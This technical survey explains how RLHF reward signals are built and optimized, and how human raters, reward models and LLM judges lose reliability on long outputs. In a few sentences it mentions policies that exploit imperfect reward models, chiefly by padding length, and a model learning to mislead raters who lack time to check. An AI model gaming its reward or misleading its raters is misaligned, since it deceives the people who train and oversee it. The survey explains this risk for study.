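# How reliable reward signals are when language models are trained on long outputs

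## How models are trained from feedback, and what makes a reward signal good

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it to imitate example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the request's text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and a training algorithm uses these scores, called the reward signal, to adjust the model's parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

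The scores can come from people, from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check such as running a program's tests (a verifiable reward). The training algorithm relies almost entirely on these scores. A scoring method that works for a paragraph can fail in several ways on a document of several thousand tokens.

### From a human choice to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of this training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the instruction-following model against the reward model.

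Suppose a model gives two answers to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" Answer A is that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon circles the Earth. Answer B is that the Earth's shadow causes the phases, which is wrong because that shadow causes lunar eclipses. A person picks A. Developers collect many such choices. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, they used about 33,000 prompts at this step.

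The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. Training minimizes −log P over all the recorded choices, where P is the predicted probability of each choice. If the person chose A, the loss for this pair is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, it would be 1.17, and training would push the scores harder toward the right order. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would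 fit the data equally well, and a single score has no absolute meaning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) points out that although the reward model learns from pairs, it later scores each output on its own.

The model in this example is a classifier reward model, which reads an output and returns one number. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reward models on long texts, compares this type with generative reward models, also called LLM judges. Developers give a generative reward model, which is a language model, instructions for judging, the prompt and one or more outputs, and it writes a score or a choice, often with reasons. The classifier computes its score from the model's internal state at the last token, so that one state has to contain everything relevant from a long output. A judge that writes out reasons can assess parts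 of the text one by one before it reaches a verdict, though it may not.

### From a score to an update

The model under training now becomes the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. In the second, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β controls the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough can produce outputs that score well without being good.

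A toy case shows what β does. Suppose that the policy can write only answer A or answer B and starts out equally likely to write either. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1 it writes A 69% of the time, and with β = 0.2 it does so 98% of the time. (Many developers who train on verifiable rewards switch the penalty off altogether, according to Lambert.)

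A real policy has far too many possible outputs for this calculation, so training algorithms sample some outputs and make small adjustments. Most of them use a version of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

For each of the T tokens in an output, the gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable, given the tokens before it. The advantage A_t measures how much better the result was than expected. The update makes the token more probable if A_t is positive and less probable if it is negative. The simplest advantage is the output's score minus a baseline, such as the average score of other outputs for the same prompt. A suitable baseline makes individual updates vary less without changing the average update.

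Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the early RLHF systems, gets its baseline from another trained model, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits each update: it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the probability has moved a set amount in that direction from its value when the policy produced the output. Xiao and Zhu count four models in this set-up: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the value function.

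Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is common in training models to reason and does not use a value function. It samples a group of outputs to one prompt and computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, the mean is 0.6, and the first output gets an advantage of about +1.21 and the last about −1.41. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage. Standard GRPO also averages over the length of each output, so a token in a short output affects the update more than a token in a long one with the same advantage. Lambert says this difference can lead a model to reason at needless length, and several variants remove it.

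Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form no new outputs either. It trains the policy on the human choices themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_c is the chosen output and y_r the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. Say β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 3 and lowered that of answer B by 5, relative to the reference. The difference is 0.8, and the implied probability of a preference for A is 0.69, as before. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one human choice acts on every token of both answers.

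### One score, after the last token

In the standard setup, the reward is zero at every token except the last. Xiao and Zhu assume this in their derivation, and it matches practice, because a classifier reward model scores only complete outputs and a checker can't grade a math answer until the model has written it. Researchers call one score for a whole output an outcome reward. RLHF systems also don't use discounting, which reinforcement learning usually uses to make later rewards count less, because the score is for the whole text and there is no reason to give its opening less weight.

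A 400-token answer with one false sentence gets a single score, and GRPO assigns that score, after normalization, to all 400 tokens. PPO gives different tokens different advantages, but its value function is also trained on final scores, and the differences are estimates of where the reward came from. PPO often applies a KL penalty to each token as well, but that penalty measures drift from the reference model, not whether a sentence is true.

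Developers usually cap the length of generation to save computing time, so some outputs break off before they are finished. A reward model may score these unpredictably. Lambert recommends scoring only finished outputs and giving the rest a fixed penalty. The penalty applies more often in tasks that need longer outputs.

### Four properties of a reward signal

People call a reward signal "unreliable" for at least four reasons: the scores are wrong, they depend on something irrelevant, the training updates vary erratically, or the signal does not show which part of the output earned the score. We call the corresponding properties accuracy, bias, noise and location.

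Suppose the Moon prompt asks for three paragraphs, and we measure an answer's quality by how many of them are correct. An ideal scorer gives each correct paragraph a 1 and each incorrect one a 0, and the training algorithm samples many answers before each update. We can then make this setup worse in one respect at a time.

If the scorer applies the shadow theory, the scores become inaccurate. False paragraphs about the phases get a 1 and true ones a 0, so worse answers outscore better ones. The scores still don't depend on length or style, don't change on a second reading, and apply to particular paragraphs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. This share depends on which pairs are tested. During training the reward model scores the policy's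 own outputs, which may differ a good deal from those in a benchmark.

Accuracy in this sense is also not enough for fast learning, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, which makes training slow. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the lower bound on training time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it. In some of them, a policy did better when trained on an imperfect reward model with well-separated scores than on the true reward.

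A biased scorer can rank answers of unequal quality correctly and still mislead training. Suppose the scorer can judge astronomy again, but adds a tenth of a point for every hundred words in a paragraph. As long as no two answers differ by more than a few hundred words, an answer with more correct paragraphs still gets the higher total, so a test on pairs of unequal quality shows no errors. But once all three paragraphs are correct, the model can raise its score only by writing more, and training will push it to do so. This is length bias, a tendency to score longer outputs higher than their quality warrants.

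Noise can occur even when every score is right. Suppose the policy gets the third paragraph right one time in ten, and the algorithm samples only four answers per update. About two thirds of these groups contain no correct third paragraph, so the policy learns nothing about that paragraph from them. An occasional group that does contain one then causes a large change. The average direction is correct, but individual updates differ greatly. With 64 answers per update, about one group in a thousand would have no correct third paragraph. An inconsistent scorer also adds noise, but then some of the individual scores are wrong too.

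Razin and colleagues warn against confusing the variance of rewards, meaning the spread of scores across outputs, with the variance of gradient estimates, which is noise in the sense used here. Training needs enough variance in rewards, because identical scores give no way to tell outputs apart.

Suppose the ideal scorer reports only the total of its marks, "2 out of 3", so that the only information lost is where the errors are. The ranking of answers is still perfect, length still has no effect, and the algorithm again samples many answers. But the total doesn't show which paragraph is false, so if the answer scores above average, the update makes that paragraph's tokens more probable along with the rest. Working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives the example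 of an agent (a model that acts over many turns, using tools) that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then dozens of correct moves. If the task fails, the wrong call and the correct moves all get the same penalty.

Over many samples, false paragraphs appear more often in low-scoring answers, so the average update still discourages them. But because the reward doesn't show where the errors are, the updates are noisier and training needs more samples. This is one reason people treat the faults of a reward signal as a single problem, though they need different fixes. Sampling more outputs reduces noise but leaves a length bias unchanged. A process reward, which comes from judging each step or section separately, shows where the errors are, but it is of little use if those judgments are wrong.

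### How long is "long"?

"Long" covers a wide range of lengths. According to Zhang, outputs in early RLHF ran to about 500 tokens. Huang and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks for reward models used texts of tens to hundreds of tokens. Their benchmark excludes texts under 200 tokens. Its preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and its rejected ones 2,741, and the longest text has 36,545. Preferred responses average 995 tokens when the model answers from retrieved documents and 6,182 in mathematics.

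According to Zhang, outputs in reasoning training range from about 500 tokens for school arithmetic to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Lambert says answers to some reasoning problems exceed 100,000 tokens. Agent runs are even longer, often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over ten to a hundred or more turns. A result about "long" outputs may therefore concern a 600-token answer to an everyday question or a 30,000-token solution whose last line a program can check, and there is no reason to assume that findings about one apply to the other.

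## How reliably people judge long texts

RLHF begins with a person choosing between two outputs. A rater can compare two short answers about the Moon in a minute, but may overlook a false claim deep in a research report of several thousand words when comparing two such reports. Two raters may notice the same things and still disagree, because one cares most about citations and the other about coverage. Raters may also be tired or short of time.

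These causes damage a reward model in different ways. When raters overlook errors, the recorded choices are wrong, often in the same direction for every rater. When raters have different priorities, the reward model learns a blend of their standards. Fatigue and haste add noise and make raters overlook more errors.

Long texts rarely come with a known right answer, so most studies measure how often raters agree with one another. Suppose that one of two outputs really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Then

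$$P(\text{two raters agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two raters agree 68% of the time, each is right with probability q = 0.8, and a majority vote of three such raters would be right about 90% of the time. This assumes that raters make errors independently. If they all skim the last third of a report, they will agree on the same wrong judgments about it.

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments for reasons unrelated to length. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of model responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases.

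### Agreement and length

The largest body of data comes from machine translation. At the yearly WMT conference, bilingual raters score translated news from 0 to 100, first by segment (roughly a sentence) and then as whole documents. In 2019 they saw one segment at a time before the full text appeared, while in 2020 they had the whole document on screen throughout. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares agreement between raters in the two years using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. In the 2020 data, agreement on document scores fell as documents got longer. In the 2019 data, it leveled off for the longest documents, where it was higher than in 2020.

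The 2019 result may overstate how reliably raters judge long documents. The time they spent on a document score stopped increasing at around 20 segments, and for long documents their overall scores matched their own segment scores less closely. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suspect that long blocks of text discouraged the raters, who fell back on "safe" scores. Raters who do this can agree with each other without judging the text carefully. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the two campaigns used different documents and different translation systems.

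*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) found almost no correlation between the length of a text and how much raters disagreed about it. The raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts for how subjective they were, but the longest had only 6,000 characters, a few pages. The researchers left out longer texts partly because a rater might forget the beginning and score only the ending, so the study couldn't test whether that happens.

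*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software repositories, tests this more indirectly by comparing a human panel's scores with those of a panel of language models. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.98 for answers under 100 words and at 0.92 for answers over 300 words. The drop is small, and if the human scores for long answers were mostly noise, they could not correlate this strongly with the models' scores.

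None of these studies varied length alone. Longer texts also differ in subject, difficulty and number of errors, and any of these could lower agreement. Researchers could isolate the effect of length by planting the same errors in a short and a long version of one text and counting how many the raters find in each. Such controlled evidence is scarce, so it is not known how much of the decline is due to length itself.

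### What raters overlook

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that people don't read everything they judge. The researchers blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. The responses averaged only about 140 words, and the researchers had already removed the longest tenth of the items, so people skip parts of even fairly short texts. Raters who reread a response agreed more with others. Agreement was lower when reading times were long, probably because people spend longer on pairs that are hard to choose between.

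A rater who rarely misses any single error is still likely to miss at least one when a text contains many. A rater with a 90% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, finds both errors in a text with two 81% of the time, but finds all the errors in a text with ten only 35% of the time. Reading every line also doesn't guarantee attention. The meta-analysis *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* cites research that puts mind wandering at about 20–40% of reading time.

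In *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality*, Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues (2020) report data that may show translators overlooking errors in longer segments. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of TED talks. Overall, they marked more errors per word in longer segments, but marked mistranslations peaked in short segments and then declined. The translators also agreed less with each other on longer segments. Elbayad and colleagues suggest that marking every error in a long segment is mentally taxing. They also suggest that short segments are more fluent, which makes a mistranslated word easier to classify.

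Judges also often rush. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges had to pick the human-written text from a pair, and could expand each document to read more. In 76.3% of responses they expanded neither, and the fastest quarter of responses took under 10.6 seconds. Their choices split in almost the same proportions in early, middle and late pairs, which is evidence against fatigue building up over a session, although people who skim from the start can't become much less careful. Time limits become more dangerous once a model trains on the raters' verdicts, because it can learn to mislead people who lack time to check.

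In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to limit these problems when they collected preferences on pairs of research reports for more than 5,000 questions. Their 16 experts had to read both reports in full before comparing them. The researchers expected this to take 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any verdict that took under three minutes. No expert could judge more than 30 pairs a day or work more than four hours without a break. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. These rules limit haste and fatigue, but experts may still want different things from a report.

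### Experts comparing research reports

The most detailed recent evidence on texts of this kind comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026). Five hired experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, compared reports on computer science questions. The reports came from six systems that search the literature and write long answers with citations. For each question, an expert read three reports and ranked them, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question on average. Two experts judged each of 200 questions, and they agreed on 55.0% of the resulting 600 pairs of reports.

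Agreement of 55% is better than it sounds, because two people choosing at random among three verdicts (the first report is better, the second is better, or a tie) would agree only a third of the time. Hwang and colleagues also counted a disagreement whenever only one expert declared a tie. They report that half credit for these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but this can't be quite right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would produce 82.9% if only one expert had declared a tie in 27.9% of the pairs, and the experts would then have picked opposite reports in 17.1%.

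Other evaluations of research reports give higher figures: 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. It would be a mistake to conclude that their raters were more reliable. Imagine two raters who judge 100 pairs. They pick the same report in 40 pairs and opposite reports in 20. In 10 pairs both see a tie, and in 30 only one of them does. Their agreement depends on the rule for ties:

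| Rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 50% |
| Half credit when only one rater sees a tie | 65% |
| Ties forbidden, and undecided raters guess | 60% |
| Pairs with any tie left out | 67% |

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at a strong and a weak system, agreement rose to 73.1%, but for the two best systems it was 55.3%. The three evaluations with higher figures each compared three or four systems instead of six. Some studies don't report how often people agree with each other. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one reviewer judge 80 pairs of reports, and their automatic evaluator matched 86.25% of the verdicts. Because there was no second reviewer, it is unknown whether another person would have matched more or fewer of them.

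Disagreement about single reports matters less when the goal is to rank systems. Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' preferences with an automatic judge's scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.40 for the six systems, with scores averaged over all questions, and 0.25 for individual reports. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the values were 0.60 and 0.36. The experts consistently placed one system, Elicit, lower than the automatic judge did. Without Elicit, the system-level value rose to 0.70, or 1.00 where the experts agreed. A correlation over five or six systems is fragile, but the gap between systems and single reports is to be expected because random disagreements cancel out in an average.

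Reinforcement learning needs scores for single outputs, so the lower figures apply. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, which averages out some of the random disagreement among raters, so this disagreement mostly increases the number of comparisons required. Averaging doesn't correct an error that all raters overlook.

The experts disagreed partly because they overlooked errors and partly because they had different priorities. In a second round, they also graded each report's relevance, coverage and citations separately. One expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely. Another gave more weight to relevance and to whether the cited sources supported the claims, so these two would disagree about some reports even if both read every word.

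In a smaller follow-up, five experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the automatic judge had disagreed about relevance. They could see the judge's reasons where it had given any, and they stood by their own verdict in only 15–17% of cases. On questions near their field, they were more willing to adopt the judge's answer, which suggests that they had missed something, though reading a written reason can also persuade someone to abandon a correct verdict. On questions they had written themselves, they more often called the difference subjective. Both oversights and subjective differences were present, but five experts are too few to estimate the share of each.

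### Judging smaller units

If a long text is too much to judge at once, raters can judge it piece by piece. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries. It also surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that few had people judge long summaries. Of these papers, 101 had no human evaluation, and another 17 had people judge only short summaries. Of the remaining 44, 37 asked raters to judge the summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

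In their own experiment, Krishna and colleagues asked raters how faithful 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, were to their sources. Some raters scored whole summaries. Others marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three raters judged each summary by each method. For summaries of science fiction stories, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 points on a 100-point scale when they scored whole summaries and 6.8 when they marked clauses. The drop was smaller for biomedical papers, from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 when the summarizing models could not copy long phrases from the source. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

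Part of this gain comes from averaging. If a rater's mistakes on different clauses are independent, the standard deviation of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clauses, so judging half as many clauses should increase it by 41%. When Krishna and colleagues gave each rater a random half of the clauses, it rose by 30–40%, although some of that increase came from the raters having judged different halves. A less variable score is useful for training, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

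In a separate test of accuracy, the researchers altered 50 clauses to make them false and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters classified 93% correctly, at a median of 41 seconds per clause. The researchers did not run the same test with whole-summary ratings, so the result doesn't show that clause-level judgment finds more errors. At that speed and accuracy, a rater would need more than two hours to check a report with 200 clauses and would get about 14 of them wrong.

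The translation data also favor small units. If two document scores within 15 points count as agreement, kappa in 2019 was 0.28 for whole-document scores and 0.43 for averages of segment scores. In 2020, when raters could see the whole document while they scored each segment, the figures were 0.33 and 0.39. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that raters without context give high scores because they can't see errors of coherence, though the different documents may also explain why agreement on segment averages fell. If their suggestion is right, raters in 2019 agreed more partly because none of them could see those errors.

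The same problem would be worse in a long report. Suppose chapter 2 gives the number of patients in a trial as 400 and chapter 7 gives it as 240. Each number looks fine on its own, so a rater without the trial's records must compare the two chapters to notice the error. Checking every pair is impractical, since 200 claims form 19,900 pairs. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness, gave every clause equal weight, and warn that their findings may not carry over to coherence or to whether a summary covers what matters.

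In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers did better when they compared whole answers than when they scored them against a rubric, or list of criteria. The researchers had a model answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practicing attorneys either scored the answers or picked the better of two. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The gap was narrower for individual judgments, with comparisons favoring the intended winner 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where chance is 50%. The intended quality was also correlated with length, so attorneys who reacted to length alone could have recovered part of the order. A rubric also differs from a clause-by-clause check, because it lists features to look for and can miss a strength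 or weakness that its writer left out.

Raters can also score each segment with the whole document in front of them, as they did at WMT in 2020. Raters there agreed with each other more on document scores than in 2019, and their document scores followed their own segment scores more closely, but they took 68% longer to score the same number of segments.

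## How reward model accuracy changes with output length

Reward models and LLM judges process the whole text and don't tire as human raters do, but an error on page nine may still have no effect on the score. The standard tests of reward models can't detect this problem because their texts are too short. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, found that average answer lengths in seven such tests ranged from 94 to 446 tokens. Answers average 195 tokens in RewardBench, the most widely used test, and 312 in its successor, RewardBench 2.

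Three newer benchmarks use longer texts, and reward models appear to do poorly in the main results of all three. Part of each result comes from the test's design and has little to do with length.

### Long answers and short ones

The answers in Long-form RewardBench, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, average about 3,000 tokens. In four of its five subjects (open questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat and writing), a reward model picks the best of four answers. In mathematics it chooses between two, because the researchers had trouble finding three wrong solutions for every right one. Random guessing would score about 30% overall. The best score is 74.9%, from a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier with only 3 billion parameters. The generative models GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored within half a point of it.

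A reward model that picks the best of four answers on 75% of questions gets between 75% and 92% of the individual comparisons right. To get a question right, it has to score the best answer above each of the other three. When it fails, it gets between one and three of those comparisons wrong.

Huang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that reward models lag significantly on long texts. Most of the same models score between 84% and 95% on RewardBench, but that test has only two answers per question. On RewardBench 2, where most questions have four, the 22 models they list average 71.8%, against 70.2% on the long texts, and seven of them do better on the long texts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark than on the original RewardBench, although the answers in both are short. Most of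 the apparent effect of length therefore comes from using a harder test. But RewardBench 2 and the long-text test cover different subjects, so their similar averages don't prove that length has no effect.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is a clear exception. It scores 71.5% on the long texts. Huang and colleagues give its RewardBench 2 score as 74.5%, but Malik and colleagues and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the series, both report 84.1%, almost 13 points above its score on the long texts. Its developers trained it on contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, far above the average length here, so unfamiliar length is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

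The labels are a bigger weakness. In the four subjects outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each question and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer beat the other three. Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, since LLM judges are among the models under test. Yet GPT-4o ranks last of the 22 models. When asked only to pick the best answer, it agreed with the labels it had helped to produce on fewer than 60% of the questions in each of these subjects. Either scoring by separate criteria changes its judgments considerably, or its judgments of long answers are unstable. The chosen answers in these subjects are also 33–55% longer on average than the rejected ones, which helps any judge that favors length.

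Even the winning score includes an odd pattern. Both Skywork-Reward-V2 models score above 85% on open questions, where no other model exceeds 61.1%, but below 58% on retrieved documents, where every other model does better. Swapping the two columns for these models would produce this pattern.

Mathematics has the longest texts and the most reliable labels, because a rule determines whether each solution is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct solution 90.2% of the time, compared with between 65% and 79% for classifiers. A generative judge can work through the problem before choosing, which a classifier can't do. Length apparently doesn't reduce accuracy much when a judge has something definite to check.

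Generative judges did much worse when they scored each answer separately instead of choosing among four. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 69.2% to 36.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, because the judges often gave several answers the same score and the benchmark counts a tie with the best answer as an error. In reinforcement learning, a tie does less harm than a wrong ranking because it doesn't push the policy toward either output. But training algorithms such as GRPO need a score for each output, so the lower figures better reflect actual use.

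### One error in a longer text

To isolate the effect of length, researchers need to put the same kind of error into short and long texts. Huang and colleagues did this to test two reward models. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then paired two copies of an answer, inserting a false or harmful passage into one and a sound counterpart at the same place in the other. A reward model was correct if it preferred the sound copy.

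The number of insertions grew with length, at one per thousand tokens, which gives 36 places per prompt across the eight lengths. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that makes 36 × 100 × 2 = 7,200 pairs. This matches the reported number, so each pair seems to differ by a single error.

GPT-4o did relatively well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew. It was more likely to miss an error in the middle than one near the beginning or end, a pattern that researchers had already found when language models search long inputs. The classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, held up much better as length increased, but it was better at catching errors near the end. (In a separate experiment, the length of the training texts also made little difference to classifiers.)

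Huang and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to focus on the end of a text because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later. Classifiers may also do this because they compute their scores at the last token. De Langis and colleagues found that human raters, by contrast, skip the later parts of a response.

The position of errors can account for some of GPT-4o's decline in accuracy on longer texts. Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors in the first and last thousand tokens and 60% of those in between. If errors are spread evenly, it will catch 90% of them in a 2,000-token text, which has no middle, and 67.5% in an 8,000-token text, where 6,000 of the tokens are in the middle. A policy trained on this judge's scores is penalized less, on average, for an error in a middle chapter than for one in the introduction.

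The test covers only two models, both from 2024. The results appear as heat maps without exact figures, so the size of the decline is hard to state. The setting is also artificial, because two outputs in training almost never differ in only one passage.

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, planted false information in 54 Korean chatbot answers and kept only errors that three human reviewers had all recognized. When the generative judges GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded one answer at a time, each pointed out the error in just 9 of the 54. Of the 34 errors that altered a single word, GPT-4o caught one and Claude none. Of the seven that altered a whole paragraph, GPT-4o caught four and Claude six. When given the altered answer alongside the original, GPT-4o picked the original 67% of the time and Claude 69%, although their written reasons were sometimes invented.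 Two classifiers picked the original 43% and 39% of the time, which is below chance but could be bad luck with so few pairs. Newer judges are probably better, but judges can miss errors even without the added difficulty of a long answer.

### Judges compared with experts

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets with human rather than machine-made reference judgments, and its outputs average 9,250 tokens. They tested eight generative judges with four kinds of prompt: a plain request, one with a rubric, one with reference material such as a correct answer, and one with both. Across the 32 combinations of judge and prompt, judges matched the human verdict 56% of the time on average. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67%.

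| Texts | What the judge assesses | Median tokens | Mean accuracy | As texts get longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with a final answer | Whether the answer is correct | 1,700 | 0.67 | Falls |
| Creative writing | Which text is better | 2,200 | 0.58 | Steady or rises |
| Medical reviews | Which has more insight | 4,500 | 0.50 | No clear pattern |
| Research reports in Chinese | Overall quality | 9,600 | 0.65 | Best in the second-shortest quarter |
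| Research reports in Chinese and English | Structure, presentation and bias | 9,600 | 0.45 | Falls |
| Scientific surveys | Structure and content | 35,900 | 0.55 | Falls |

Chen and colleagues are too harsh in describing the 56% as only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the human one exactly, ties included, and a refusal or a text too long for the judge counts as an error, so a judge can score below 50% and still be informative. On the mixed-language research reports, GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt matched 35% of the human preferences, yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the human scores, whereas guessing would give about zero.

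Some judges also lost accuracy by favoring one position. In 62% of the creative-writing pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the text in the same position before and after the researchers swapped the two. Each of these pairs counts as half right. Since the judge's overall accuracy was 58%, it must have been right about 72% of the time on the remaining pairs, if there were no ties. Judging both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts would remove much of this bias.

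Disagreement among the human experts also limits the scores. The Chinese research reports come from DeepResearch Bench, where agreement among the experts was 68.4%. Judges with a rubric matched the experts' average verdict on those reports 71% of the time. They may therefore be about as reliable there as another expert, although the two percentages may treat ties differently.

Chen and colleagues tested four of the stronger judges with plain prompts and divided each dataset into quarters by length. Accuracy fell with length on three datasets but did not fall steadily on the others. The declines are weaker evidence that length itself reduces accuracy than they appear, because longer examples also differ in other ways.

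The surveys are the clearest case of length being confounded with the source of the text. Each topic has four surveys. One is by human authors and averages 23,400 tokens, one is from a simple automatic system and averages 2,200, and two are from more elaborate systems and average 42,400 and 47,000. The researchers sorted pairs by the average length of the two texts, so the shortest pairs mostly compare the simple system with human authors, and the longest compare the two elaborate systems with each other. Texts from two similar systems are likely to be closer in quality, so judges could find the longest pairs hardest even if length itself had no effect.

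For the reasoning texts, difficulty is a likely explanation. A judge with a plain prompt has to work out the correct answer itself, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Once the judges had a reference answer, their average accuracy on this dataset rose from 55% to 82%. The reference would not have helped so much if they had been unable to read the solutions.

Rubrics, which some developers also use as training rewards, helped less consistently, raising accuracy on both sets of research reports but lowering it on the medical reviews. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before its verdict lowered its average accuracy from 58% to 53%, whereas generative judges had an advantage in mathematics.

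A judge model can overrate a long answer. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The 12,000-token answer explained the software at length but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge seems to have rewarded the answer's broad coverage, which would not have fit in a short answer.

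### Long inputs

A judge may also have to read a long document to grade a short answer about it. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested this with Long-RewardBench, which is separate from the similarly named Long-form RewardBench. They gave generative reward models a question, a document or other context of up to 128,000 tokens, and two to four answers to compare. They varied the length of the context, not of the answers.

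When the context is long, the judge has to find the passages relevant to the question, in text that may be largely irrelevant, and check the answer against them. Judging a long output is different because any sentence may be wrong, and the judge has to combine many small merits and faults into one verdict. The tasks overlap because the output is also part of the judge's context. For example, four reports of 9,000 tokens each take up 36,000 tokens of that context.

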